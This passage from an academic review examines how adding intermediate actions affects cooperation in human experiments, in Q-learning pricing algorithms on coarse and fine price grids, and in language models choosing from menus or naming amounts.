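Cooperation among strangers rose by 12 points with the constant return (p = 0.06) and by 20 points with the early bonus (p = 0.004), but hardly changed with the late bonus. These estimates adjust for differences between sessions and participants. No version significantly changed cooperation in fixed pairs, but the late bonus significantly reduced the share of the possible gains from giving that these pairs achieved (their efficiency).

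Camera and colleagues treat the constant return as the pure test of adding actions, since each point is worth the same as in the two-level game. On that test the evidence is suggestive, because the result narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold. But all three versions are refinements of the same two-level game, which has no partial gifts and so doesn't determine what they are worth. The effect of adding the same eleven amounts depended on what they were worth, so there is no single effect of having thirteen actions instead of two.

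The 2022 draft of the paper describes the largest increase as roughly 50%, but the raw averages give 41% (from 0.44 to 0.62), and the adjusted increase of 20 points is about 46% of the two-level average. In the abstract of a 2023 version, Camera and colleagues write that strangers in some conditions came close to the results of fixed pairs. In the 2022 draft, the gap between strangers and fixed pairs with the early bonus was still 21 points in cooperation and 16 in efficiency. A journal version followed in 2026.

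First-round choices suggest how the increase came about. Among strangers, the share of givers who gave nothing was 22 percentage points lower with the constant return than in the two-level game, and 30 percentage points lower with the early bonus. The share who gave all 6 points hardly changed, so people who would otherwise have given nothing seem to have made partial gifts instead. With the late bonus, the share who gave nothing fell by only 6 percentage points, which was not significant, while the share who gave everything fell by 16 percentage points, significant at the 10% level. In that version, partial gifts seem to have replaced full gifts more often than they replaced giving nothing.

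People with more choices did not always give more at the start. Over the first four games, strangers with the constant return opened with an average gift of 60% of the maximum, compared with 65% in the two-level game. Cooperation declined during the two-level games, as it usually does among strangers, but was more stable with the constant return and the early bonus.

Camera and colleagues also used a statistical model to sort players into two types, which gave on average 26% and 85% of the maximum. The estimated share of the more generous type rose from 39% in the two-level game to 69% with the constant return and 73% with the early bonus. However, it also rose to 61% with the late bonus, where cooperation did not increase. A 61% share implies average cooperation of about 62%, far above the 43% that the strangers actually achieved with the late bonus. The model therefore gives only weak support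 for the idea that partial gifts made more people generous.

### Other comparisons

An earlier study, *Does the Size of the Action Set Matter for Cooperation?* (Gangadharan and Nikiforakis, 2009), compared two contribution levels with ten in a public goods game with a known number of rounds. According to Martínez-Martínez and Normann's description of the study, groups of four were somewhat more cooperative with two levels in the early rounds but not later, and the number of levels made no difference in pairs.

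*An Experimental Study of Finitely and Infinitely Repeated Linear Public Goods Games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017) also compared two contribution levels with ten. Martínez-Martínez and Normann report that people in this experiment tended to cooperate more with two levels when the game had a known end, while Camera and colleagues report no effect in fixed pairs when the game had no known end. These reports could both be correct because they concern different conditions. Camera and colleagues date the result to 2019, but their reference list contains only the 2017 article. The experiment's results also suggest that people cooperate more when a two-action game is described as contributing to a pool than when it is presented as a standard prisoner's dilemma. Comparing a two-action prisoner's dilemma with a ten-action public goods game would therefore confuse the effect of the description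 with the effect of the action set.

In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Heuer and Orland had people play a single round. Some chose one action, while others decided how many of ten possible partners they would cooperate with. Those who chose a number cooperated less. They could cooperate partially only across the set of partners, since each partner still met with either full cooperation or full defection. Cooperating with five partners out of ten therefore treats some worse than others, unlike setting a slider to 0.5, which treats everyone the same.

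Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) studied gradual cooperation more directly in *Building Trust*. They used a repeated trust game, in which one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who can repay it or keep it. Some players had only two levels of trust, and others had three, which let them start small. Some players did build trust gradually, and how much this helped depended on the circumstances. Camera and colleagues say the advantage of this approach is that it gives players a better chance to find out whether a partner is trustworthy. The slider players could also have built cooperation gradually, but Martínez-Martínez and Normann found that too few were willing to raise their level first and wait for others to follow.

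The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Actions compared | Horizon | Matching and group size | Effect of more actions on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Martínez and Normann | 2 and a slider | Random end, continuous time | Same group throughout a game, 2 to 9 players | Lower, especially in small groups |
| Camera and colleagues, pairs | 2 and 13 | Random end | Fixed pairs | No significant change |
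| Camera and colleagues, strangers | 2 and 13 | Random end | Groups of 12, new pairs each round | Higher in two versions, unchanged in one |
| Gangadharan and Nikiforakis | 2 and 10 | Known end | Fixed groups of 2 or 4 | Lower early on in groups of 4, unchanged in pairs |
| Lugovskyy and colleagues | 2 and 10 | Known end | Public goods groups | Lower |
| Lugovskyy and colleagues | 2 and more than 2 | Random end | Fixed pairs | No effect |
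| Heuer and Orland | One choice and a split across 10 partners | One round | Two-player game | Lower |
| Kartal and colleagues | 2 and 3 levels of trust | Random end | Two-player trust game | Depends on the circumstances |

### Possible reasons for the conflicting results

The slider experiment and the helping game both had random endings, so the way the games ended cannot explain the main disagreement. Extra actions may still harm cooperation more when players know which round is last. The two public goods studies with a known end both found some negative effect, but two studies are too few to be sure.

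Camera and colleagues focus on the difference between partners and strangers. Players in a fixed pair can reward or punish each other directly, so they may not need partial gifts to establish cooperation. Strangers cannot do this, and partial gifts may serve as a substitute. Fixed pairs also gave 81% of the maximum with only two levels, which left little room for improvement. Camera and colleagues accept that partial gifts might help pairs in a less favourable game. Neither point explains why a slider reduced cooperation in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's pairs, who could also respond directly to each other.

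The value of partial cooperation explains the differences between Camera and colleagues' three versions much better than it explains the differences between studies. If it were the main cause, the slider should have reduced cooperation most with defensive payoffs, where partial cooperation is worth least, and least with offensive payoffs, where it is worth most. In pairs, the estimated falls with these two payoffs were almost the same, at 16 and 17 points. The largest fall came with neutral payoffs, where the gains are proportional to the level of cooperation. Gains are also proportional in the helping game with a constant return, but there the extra levels made no difference to pairs and seemed to help strangers.

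Another possible explanation is that extra levels make other people's behaviour harder to read, but two results count against it. If a player in a large group sees that average cooperation is 0.75 and there are only two actions, the player can tell that a quarter of the group is defecting. With a slider, everyone might be cooperating at 0.75. Yet the slider reduced cooperation most in pairs, where each player could see the other's exact level. Strangers in the helping game saw only an average, and they cooperated more when they had more levels.

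Timing seems a more promising explanation. In the helping game, only one player in a pair acts in each round, so the first giver can begin with a generous gift and the other can match it. In the slider experiment, both players choose at once and can adjust within a fraction of a second. If one drops from 1 to 0.9, the other can answer with 0.85, and a series of small cuts, which players with only two actions cannot make, can soon bring both to zero. Martínez-Martínez and Normann likewise suggest that intermediate levels led conflict to escalate instead of helping cooperation grow gradually.

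The slider may also have reduced cooperation because the game ran in continuous time, where there was more cooperation to lose. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, found much higher cooperation in continuous time than in comparable games with separate rounds. The public goods studies with separate rounds found no effect of extra actions in fixed pairs, which fits this explanation. But none of these experiments varied both the timing and the action set, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

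Adding intermediate actions raises average cooperation if they attract people who would otherwise defect, and lowers it if they attract people who would otherwise cooperate fully. Both patterns appear in the first round of the helping game. Almost no groups with the slider cooperated fully, which suggests the second pattern. Either effect can grow in later rounds as players respond to what they have seen.

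In these experiments, cooperation rates with two actions don't reliably predict how extra actions will affect cooperation. Strangers in the helping game fit the idea that extra actions help when many people defect and harm when most cooperate, since they gave only 44% of the maximum with two levels and extra levels helped. But Martínez-Martínez and Normann's groups of nine cooperated even less with two actions, at 13%, and the slider brought no clear improvement.

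It is also unclear what draws people to intermediate actions. Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics Guide the Implementation of Social Preferences in One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, found that a substantial share of people cooperated at exactly half, however large the benefit of cooperating, which suggests a simple rule of thumb. Giving exactly half would also suit players in the helping game who want to avoid a round with no earnings. Yet Camera and colleagues found that few players opened with a gift of 3, or with the smallest gift that triggered a bonus. People moved away from giving nothing, but they did not settle on a single compromise.

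Camera and colleagues instead suggest that giving everything shows a stronger commitment when the giver could have given a little than when the only alternative was to give nothing. They cite related evidence from a one-shot trust game in *Investment Choice Architecture in Trust Games* (Gomez-Miñambres, Schniter and Shields, 2021), where more options made trust a clearer signal and increased repayment, but did not increase trust itself. Among strangers, only the receiver sees the full gift, and the receiver cannot recognise the giver later. Everyone else sees only the group average. Camera and colleagues did not measure what players believed about one another, so their experiment cannot confirm this explanation.

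### Relevance to AI agents

Intermediate actions can affect how much people cooperate even when the extreme actions and their payoffs stay the same. Full cooperation remained an equilibrium in both of the large experiments, but cooperation fell in one and rose among strangers in the other. Claiming that intermediate actions don't affect AI agents would require evidence from those agents.

The human results can't be used to adjust cooperation rates measured in AI agents. A slider lowered cooperation by 25 points in pairs of people, but that doesn't justify subtracting 25 points from the rate in a two-action study of language models. Even among people, the change ranged from a large fall to a moderate rise, and nobody has established why. An AI agent may also lack the motives that could explain the human behaviour. For a tabular learning algorithm, earning nothing in a round matters only through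 its effect on total payoff, and the algorithm does not interpret a large gift as a sign of commitment. Extra actions affect it in other ways, such as giving it more options to try before it can estimate their value. A language model might reproduce a human preference for the middle option because its training text contains many such compromises, but this needs testing.

Surface similarity is a poor guide to which human experiment applies. Pricing software can respond almost immediately, so its situation looks more like the slider experiment than the helping game. But if the slider reduced cooperation because people reacted to small cuts with larger ones, the result would carry over only to software that does the same. An experimenter could check whether it does by lowering one agent's level slightly and recording the other's response.

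AI agents make some of the missing comparisons easier. The two large human experiments had only three or four sessions per condition, and none of the studies varied the value of partial cooperation, the timing and the matching together. With AI agents, an experimenter can run every combination and give the same model both the small and the large action set, with no memory of the first game when it plays the second. But a thousand runs of one model are not equivalent to a thousand different people, because they can measure that model's behaviour precisely and still show little about how another model would respond to the same extra actions.

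## Learning algorithms on coarse and fine price grids

In most research on cooperation between learning algorithms, the algorithms act as sellers that set prices. They choose from a grid, a finite list of evenly spaced prices that approximates the continuous range open to a real seller. Economists call it collusion when sellers cooperate at the expense of buyers, and the best-known evidence that algorithms can learn to collude comes from a study that used a grid of only 15 prices.

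### How tabular Q-learning works

These sellers usually run tabular Q-learning, which stores one estimated long-run payoff for each pair of state and action and updates it by trial. The state is what the agent remembers, typically the prices that both sellers charged in the previous round. Q(s, p) is the agent's estimate of its total discounted profit if it charges price p in state s and afterwards always picks the price that looks best. Each round has four steps:

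1. The agent finds the row of its table for the current state s.
2. With probability ε it picks a price at random. Otherwise it picks the price with the highest entry in that row.
3. It earns a profit π and sees the new state s′.
4. It updates the entry it has just used:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

The maximum is over all prices p′ in the new state. The learning rate α determines how far one observation moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the entry is 6.0. The seller earns 0.33 and reaches a state whose highest entry is 6.4. The observation is worth 0.33 + 0.95 × 6.4 = 6.41, so the entry rises to 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × 6.41 = 6.06.

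Every other entry keeps its old value. The programmer usually lowers ε over time, so the agent experiments a lot at first and hardly at all by the end. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that Q-learning treats actions as an unordered set and doesn't take into account which price is higher. A seller therefore learns nothing about charging 1.81 from charging 1.80.

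### The pricing game of Calvano and colleagues

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning agents sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. At prices p₁ and p₂, the first seller sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. A lower price wins over some of the rival's customers but not all of them. In a single round the Nash price is about 1.47, at which each seller earns 0.223. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.92 and earns each of them 0.337. The 15 prices run from 1.43 to 1.97 in steps of about 0.04. Since the agents remember both prices from the previous round, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states, and each table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

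If the rival charges the monopoly price, a seller's most profitable undercut is a price of about 1.66, which earns 0.412 for one round. Under the discount-factor test, the threat of returning to the Nash price can then sustain the monopoly price if δ is at least about 0.4. Calvano and colleagues used 0.95, so their sellers were patient enough that they could sustain it.

The agents learned to charge well above the Nash price, which raised their profits about 85% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut for a single round. The rival responded by cutting its own price, and both prices climbed back over the next few rounds. They interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment, which would mean the high prices were not simply due to a failure to learn to compete.

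### More prices in the same range

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the simulation with grids of 15 to 200 prices, training 1,024 pairs of sellers on each grid for 2 million rounds. They kept the lowest and highest prices fixed, so adding prices only made the grid finer. They measured collusion with the collusion index, (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price), which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. Its standard deviation across pairs also fell, from 0.13 with 15 prices to less than 0.003 with 100 or 200.

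The equilibrium conditions give little reason to expect such a fall. The coarse grid already has a price very close to the best undercut of 1.66, so finer grids hardly change the most profitable way to cheat or the patience needed to resist it. They do allow smaller undercuts. A one-step cut from the monopoly price raises a seller's profit for the round by about 5% with 15 prices and by about 0.4% with 200.

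A coarse grid can also create extra equilibria in a single round, as the short price list did in the traveler's dilemma, but the effect is small here. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, calculated that with 20 prices the most profitable of these equilibria raises profit only about 4% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level.

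Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also cite Klein (2021), who studied Q-learning sellers that take turns setting prices. They report that Klein's sellers charged above the competitive level too, and that the outcome depended on how fine the price grid was.

### Added prices or thin experience

A finer grid also gives the agents much more to learn. With n prices there are n² states and n prices to evaluate in each, so the table has n³ entries. A seller updates one entry per round, and 2 million rounds go a very different distance on each grid:

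| Prices | Table entries | Average updates per entry | Weight left on the starting value | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | practically 0 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 7% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 72% | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | at least three quarters of entries never updated | 0.23 |

The fourth column assumes a learning rate of 0.15 and evenly spread updates. Each update keeps 85% of the old value, so after two updates an entry is still mostly its initial value. In practice, updates concentrate on the prices the sellers have settled on, and most other entries receive fewer than the average.

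Other results suggest that 2 million rounds is too short for the finer grids. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) used 20 prices, and their sellers needed more than 2 million rounds on average before their choices stopped changing. But longer training seems to matter little with 15 prices, judging by a single run of 10 million rounds by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, which ended with an index of 0.64.

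The level at which the index settles supports the same conclusion. A seller whose rival picks prices at random from this range does best by charging about 1.58, which corresponds to an index of 0.23. The sellers with 100 and 200 prices ended up almost exactly there, with hardly any difference between pairs. They may have learned little more than how to respond to an experimenting rival. An index above zero on the finest grid is therefore weak evidence of collusion. Untrained sellers would also score above zero. Two sellers choosing at random would have an average index of 0.5, because the middle of the range lies halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices.

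Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the fall to limited experience. They predicted it, reasoning that a finer grid spreads the same amount of exploration over more states. Their result supports that explanation, but it can't show how the added prices would affect sellers with enough experience to evaluate them.

One way to separate the two explanations is to hold the number of updates per entry at 593 and slow the decline in exploration to match. This would take about 74 million rounds with 50 prices, 593 million with 100 and 4.7 billion with 200. A test that needs less computation would enlarge the table without adding any prices. The sellers could choose among 150 labels, ten for each of the 15 original prices, with every label treated as a separate action. If the index fell as far as it does with 150 different prices, the size of the table would be enough to explain the result. Stopping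 training on the 15-price grid after 6,750 rounds, when each entry has had two updates on average, would also help. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran none of these comparisons.

The comparison that doesn't correct for limited experience is the right one for predicting how a tabular learner would behave in a market with hundreds of possible prices, because a real seller would have the same problem. At one price change an hour, even 2 million rounds would take 228 years. The corrected comparison is needed to test whether sellers collude less because they can undercut by smaller amounts.

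### How the high prices persist

Whether the 15-price result would carry over also depends on what keeps prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained a separate set of 1,024 pairs on the original grid, which reached an average index of 0.67. They then switched off learning and tested the strategies the sellers had learned. They first reproduced the earlier experiment by forcing one seller to undercut the other. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and both sellers returned to their old pattern in 1,006.

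They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival again cut its price, from 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered as they had after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had reported the same reaction earlier. This reaction doesn't rule out punishment, since a trigger strategy may respond to any departure from the agreed price, but a seller gains nothing by deterring its rival from charging more.

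The recovery has a simpler explanation. When both tables are frozen, each pair of prices determines the next, and because there are only 225 possible pairs, play must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 sets of tables, all 225 starting points lead to the same final price or cycle, so prices return to their old level after any disturbance. Even when the tables were filled at random, prices returned to their earlier level in 70% of trials, although this took 14 rounds on average, compared with 5 for the trained pairs.

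Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched sellers from different training runs. The average index fell from 0.669 with the original partners to 0.134 with the new ones. It was about the same, 0.138, when the sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. These averages cover all 225 possible starting points. If two sellers had each learned to keep a certain price when both had just charged it, they would keep charging it if they started there, but they have no shared way to return to it from other starting points.

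Eschenbaum and colleagues had already found the same breakdown with 20 prices. Sellers with frozen policies priced close to the Nash level on average when matched with strangers. Sellers that could keep learning returned to a fairly high level of collusion, but only after a very large number of rounds. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their sellers with learning switched on, the profit gain (the share of the distance from Nash to monopoly profit) dropped from 85% to about 20% before partly recovering. All three studies found an effect in the same direction, but they provide little evidence about finer grids. Eschenbaum and colleagues' 20 prices had to cover several levels of production cost, so they are about 0.07 apart, nearly twice the gap in the original 15-price grid.

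Rematching shows that the high prices depend on which sellers are paired, but it can't show whether the sellers punish each other. Many different punishment schemes can support the same price, and two sellers with different schemes might keep triggering each other's punishments indefinitely. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested for punishment more directly by matching each seller with a scripted opponent that started at a cooperative price and followed grim trigger. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers had undercut the opponent. It then punished them permanently, and they never went back to cooperating.

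The most direct test is to measure how much a seller could gain by changing its strategy. A frozen partner responds only to the last pair of prices, so finding the best reply to it is a decision problem with 225 states, which a computer can solve exactly. The best reply raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 sellers had nothing to gain. The calculation covers every strategy that uses the 15 prices, including those with a longer memory, but it excludes the prices between them. It therefore does not measure full-game regret, the most an agent could gain from any strategy in the richer game. Calculating that would require assuming how the partner responds to a price missing from its table.

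### The dispute over punishment

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) explains that collusion is genuine if a reward-punishment scheme sustains the high prices, and spurious if the algorithms have merely failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. In a 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues classified the collusion as genuine because of the response to a price cut and because it depended on the discount factor. As further evidence, they reported that in about half of their simulations the sellers reached a Nash equilibrium with respect to the prices they actually charged, and that on average a seller gave up only 0.2% of its payoff.

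Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm part of this evidence. In 92% of their pairs, undercutting for one round and then returning to the old policy was unprofitable. On average, the deviating seller gained 0.035 in the first round and lost 0.208 afterwards, so the rival's response does deter this kind of deviation. But they argue that a seller looking for profit wouldn't stop after one round. It could undercut, anticipate the reaction and keep deviating.

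Both findings can be true of the same pair if Calvano and colleagues checked only the states reached in normal play, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe. Such a check can miss a plan that profits by moving to other states. A check of all 225 states would not, because if no single price change helps a seller in any state, a longer plan cannot help either. If the earlier check already allowed for longer plans, the two results conflict, and the difference in training could be the reason. Calvano and colleagues trained their sellers until their choices had been stable for 100,000 rounds, while the main simulations of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after 2 million rounds whether or not choices had stabilized. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under Calvano and colleagues' rule, the average gain from the best reply fell to 10.4%. This suggests that longer training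 reduces the gain, though five pairs are too few to show by how much.

According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Den Boer and colleagues raised a more general objection. They showed that strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same drop and recovery, and argued that a proper test has to check every deviation by one seller. They did this for two prices, where a seller that remembers one round has only 16 ways to respond to it. With 15 prices, the number of ways has 265 digits, so on a larger grid the exact best-reply calculation is a substitute for the complete check.

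Chica and colleagues prove that high prices can also arise without punishment on any finite grid. In their model, two or more Q-learning sellers experiment for a limited time and then always choose the price that looks best. If their Q-tables start at zero, there is a positive probability that all of them charge the same high price throughout the experimental phase. They then keep charging it because none has tried undercutting. The same can happen at the competitive price, so where they end up depends on chance. The proof covers any number of prices, but the guaranteed probability shrinks as the grid grows. Two sellers who start with zeros both pick a given price in the first round with probability 1 in 225 on the 15-price grid and 1 in 40,000 with 200 prices.

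If high prices last because the sellers never learn that undercutting is profitable, a finer price grid could have two opposing effects. It gives sellers more undercuts that they may never try, which should protect a high price once they reach it. But it also makes it harder for both sellers to reach the same high price. With a fixed number of rounds, the second effect could outweigh the first.

Another algorithm may well find the undercuts that a tabular seller has missed. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) let two kinds of neural-network learner compete against a pretrained tabular seller whose policy was frozen. The tabular seller kept charging around 1.75 to 1.80, while the neural-network learners settled at about 1.60 and mostly earned more than the monopoly profit. High prices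 are unlikely to last against a rival that searches for better replies if they depend on no seller doing so.

### Sellers that reprice at different times

Calvano and colleagues' sellers always changed their prices at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues had each seller update at its own random times and varied the probability that both would update together. They kept the 15 prices and ran each setting ten times.

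Collusion depended heavily on what the sellers could observe. Sellers that saw their rival's current price colluded strongly even when the two never updated at the same time. Sellers that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update hardly colluded unless the two usually updated at the same time.

Conjeaud and colleagues also studied sellers with no memory, which can't punish rivals. When these sellers can charge only a high or a low price, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and if they update together they alternate between cooperating and competing. While both charge the low price, their estimates of its value fall until the high price looks better to both at about the same time. They then switch together, and each profits from the other's high price. If they update at different times, the first to switch meets a rival that still charges the low price, so its attempt to cooperate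 fails. In a version with 20 prices, this kind of collusion nearly vanished once the updates were fully independent.

Conjeaud and colleagues looked for punishment by comparing how trained and untrained sellers reacted to a price cut. This guards against mistaking a chance pattern for a learned one, but they did not calculate the best reply, so the objection to the original experiment applies here too. They also did not vary the number of prices for sellers with a memory, so it is unknown whether current information about the rival would also protect collusion on a fine grid, where a seller's table has to cover many more possible rival prices.

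### Algorithms that generalise across prices

Deep reinforcement learning estimates values or chooses prices with a neural network, a function with adjustable parameters, instead of a table. Each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices, so a seller that has tried 1.80 learns something about 1.81. This should ease the shortage of experience that a fine grid creates for a table.

Deng and colleagues compared tabular Q-learning with two deep learning methods on the same 15 prices. Deep Q-networks (DQN) use a neural network to estimate the value of each price, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly adjusts the probability of choosing each price. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, the average profit gain over 20 runs was about 0.6 for tabular Q-learning, 0.1 for DQN and close to 0 for PPO. Changing the algorithm can therefore matter as much as changing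 the grid. But the number of prices stayed the same, so these results don't show how DQN or PPO would behave on a finer grid.

In their other two markets, a coarse grid can distort the measurement. In one, the cheaper seller gets all the customers, production costs nothing, and total demand is 1 minus the price. Deng and colleagues take 0 as the Nash price, which is correct if sellers can choose any price. But with 15 evenly spaced prices from 0 to 1, both sellers charging 1/14 is also an equilibrium, because the only way to undercut that price is to give the product away. The profit gain at this equilibrium is 0.27, so DQN's score of about 0.3 in this market may reflect little or no cooperation. With 200 prices, the corresponding equilibrium would have a profit gain of only 0.02. In the third market, where each seller can serve only a limited number of customers, the 15-price grid allows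 single-round equilibria with profit gains of 0.27 and 0.49. All three algorithms scored between 0.3 and 0.5 there.

Frick replaced the grid with a continuous range of prices. His sellers use soft actor-critic, in which one network chooses prices and another estimates their value. Across 100 runs in Calvano and colleagues' market, the average profit gain was about 30% after 50,000 rounds, far fewer rounds than tabular learning needs. If both sellers charge the same price, that gain corresponds to a collusion index of about 0.19, close to the 0.23 that tabular sellers reached with 200 prices. The similarity may be a coincidence, since Frick also changed how the agents explore and had them maximise average profit instead of discounted profit.

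Frick also tested whether undercutting for one round was profitable. It was unprofitable in 36% of cases and usually gained very little in the rest. For the tabular sellers of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, it was unprofitable in 92% of cases. The 36% figure overstates how often Frick's sellers had learned to punish. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level, the figure was 41%, because a seller that already charges nearly the competitive price has almost nothing to gain by changing it. Where undercutting was unprofitable, Frick found responses that look like punishment. He did not test longer deviations by computing the most profitable one, and most of the tabular sellers failed that test.

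Deep learning doesn't reliably lead to competition either. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) found that PPO and DQN learned to collude in a simulated market for goods such as airline tickets, where each seller has a limited stock and a known last day of sales. A known end should rule out collusion between perfectly rational sellers, but these agents met the same opponent over many selling periods during training. PPO has even produced opposite results in two studies of the same market. Deng and colleagues found almost no profit gain after 100,000 rounds, while Frick reports in a footnote a gain above 80% within about 5,000 rounds, because each seller charged high prices regardless of what the other did. The studies differ in training length and probably in the available prices, and neither isolates the cause.

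It is therefore still unknown whether generalisation removes the grid effect. The simplest test would be to train the same kind of network on 15, 50, 100 and 200 prices. A network of the size that Deng and colleagues used, with the last two prices as input, would grow from about 5,300 parameters with 15 prices to 17,400 with 200, while a table would grow from 3,375 entries to 8 million. A flat collusion index across the four grids would suggest that thin experience caused most of the fall for tabular sellers, and a similar fall would point to the added prices. The test would need a network that colludes clearly with 15 prices, because DQN's profit gain in the original market is only 0.1, which leaves almost no room for a fall.

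## Language models choosing from a menu, naming an amount or writing freely

The list of options is part of a language model's prompt, so it can influence the model's choice as well as limit it. For a tabular pricing algorithm, an extra price adds more numbers to learn, and the name of that price has no effect.

A menu can affect how often a model cooperates by naming the cooperative move. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that changed one feature of a prisoner's dilemma prompt at a time for four models. When the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated at or near 100%, whatever the payoffs. When the moves were renamed "Circle" and "Square", all four models mixed them erratically. The model with 8 billion parameters mostly defected under the original names, but its defection, like the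 larger models' cooperation, seemed to come from recognising the game. In two of six unfamiliar, randomly generated dilemmas, it always cooperated when set to give its most probable answer.

A prompt can also supply the strategy. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) names the iterated prisoner's dilemma, offers "Cooperate" and "Defect", and suggests considering strategies such as tit-for-tat. A model that then plays tit-for-tat may only be following the suggestion. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) warns that multiple-choice questions may trigger memories of training text or reveal the purpose of an experiment, and recommends open-ended answers where feasible.

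Experimenters collect a model's move as a choice between two labels, a number in a range, or free text that they have to interpret.

### Two labels

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated a large human experiment with language models in place of people. Each agent sat on a network and chose one move per round, cooperate or defect, against all its neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and every other payoff was 0. This is slightly milder than a strict prisoner's dilemma, because an agent facing a defector earns 0 whether it cooperates or defects.

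The table gives the average share of rounds in which an agent cooperated, and the standard deviation across agents.

| Network | People: average | People: spread | Models: average | Models: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours each, fixed | 0.368 | 0.170 | 0.291 | 0.069 |
| 2 to 16 neighbours, fixed | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.314 | 0.148 |
| Four neighbours each, reshuffled every round | 0.292 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.047 |
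| 2 to 16 neighbours, reshuffled every round | 0.322 | 0.209 | 0.361 | 0.089 |

The human and model averages differ by 4 to 9 percentage points, and in both populations cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Part of this agreement comes from how the model was chosen. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first ran nine open-weight models on the first network, then picked a version of Llama 4 for the full comparison because its average was closest to the human one. The other models cooperated at markedly different rates under the same incentives.

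The individual agents matched people less well. In three of the four conditions they varied much less than people did, and they also responded differently to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of them with players that chose at random improved some measures but did not correct how the agents responded to neighbours. Those responses matter most in a richer game, where the slider experiment suggests that the response to a small cut may determine what happens next.

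In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) compared fifteen studies of language models and people in strategic games and concluded that the models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium than people. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however, cooperating more means moving further from equilibrium, so this description would fit almost any difference between models and people. His table also includes exceptions, such as a study in which Llama 3 cooperated less than people.

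The only cooperation rates Teo could extract come from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. The human figure comes from earlier literature, not from people who played alongside the model. Teo worked largely from abstracts, and two of the fifteen studies had no human participants. The comparison supports the claim that some early models cooperated more than people when choosing between two moves, but it doesn't show whether the gap depends on the format.

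### Amounts

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* reports two games in which agents built on Gemini Pro could name any amount. In the resource-allocation game, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. With two agents and a resource worth 2 to each, an agent that bids x against y earns

2x / (x + y) − x.

In the Nash equilibrium both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half the resource each but earn 0.9.

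The agents' behaviour depended on the prompt. When told to maximise profit in the current round only, they converged on the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise their total profit over several rounds, they changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. A third prompt explained that everyone would gain by cutting bids by the same factor. It told agents to signal cooperation with a bid well below the Nash level, match low bids, and punish exploitation by bidding high. With this prompt, two agents cut their bids over successive ten-round runs until they came close to the best joint outcome. In one run, an agent that had bid 0.1 against 0.2 decided to stay at 0.1, citing the "Key Insight" from its instructions.

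The paper concludes that language-model agents tend to cooperate when given several rounds and a game that is not zero-sum. But the clearest cooperation came from a prompt that contained a complete cooperative strategy. This shows that the model can carry out such a strategy when naming amounts, but not that it would find one by itself. Self-interested players would bid 0.5 throughout, because the agents knew there were ten rounds and each round has only one equilibrium.

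If agents could bid only 0.1 or 0.5, this would be an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of about 1.17, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.23. With the full range, agents can cheat slightly more profitably, since the best reply to 0.1 is about 0.35, which earns 1.21. They can also cooperate more, for example by both bidding 0.05 and earning 0.95 each. The experiments used only the full range. Running both versions with the same prompt would show whether the range itself matters.

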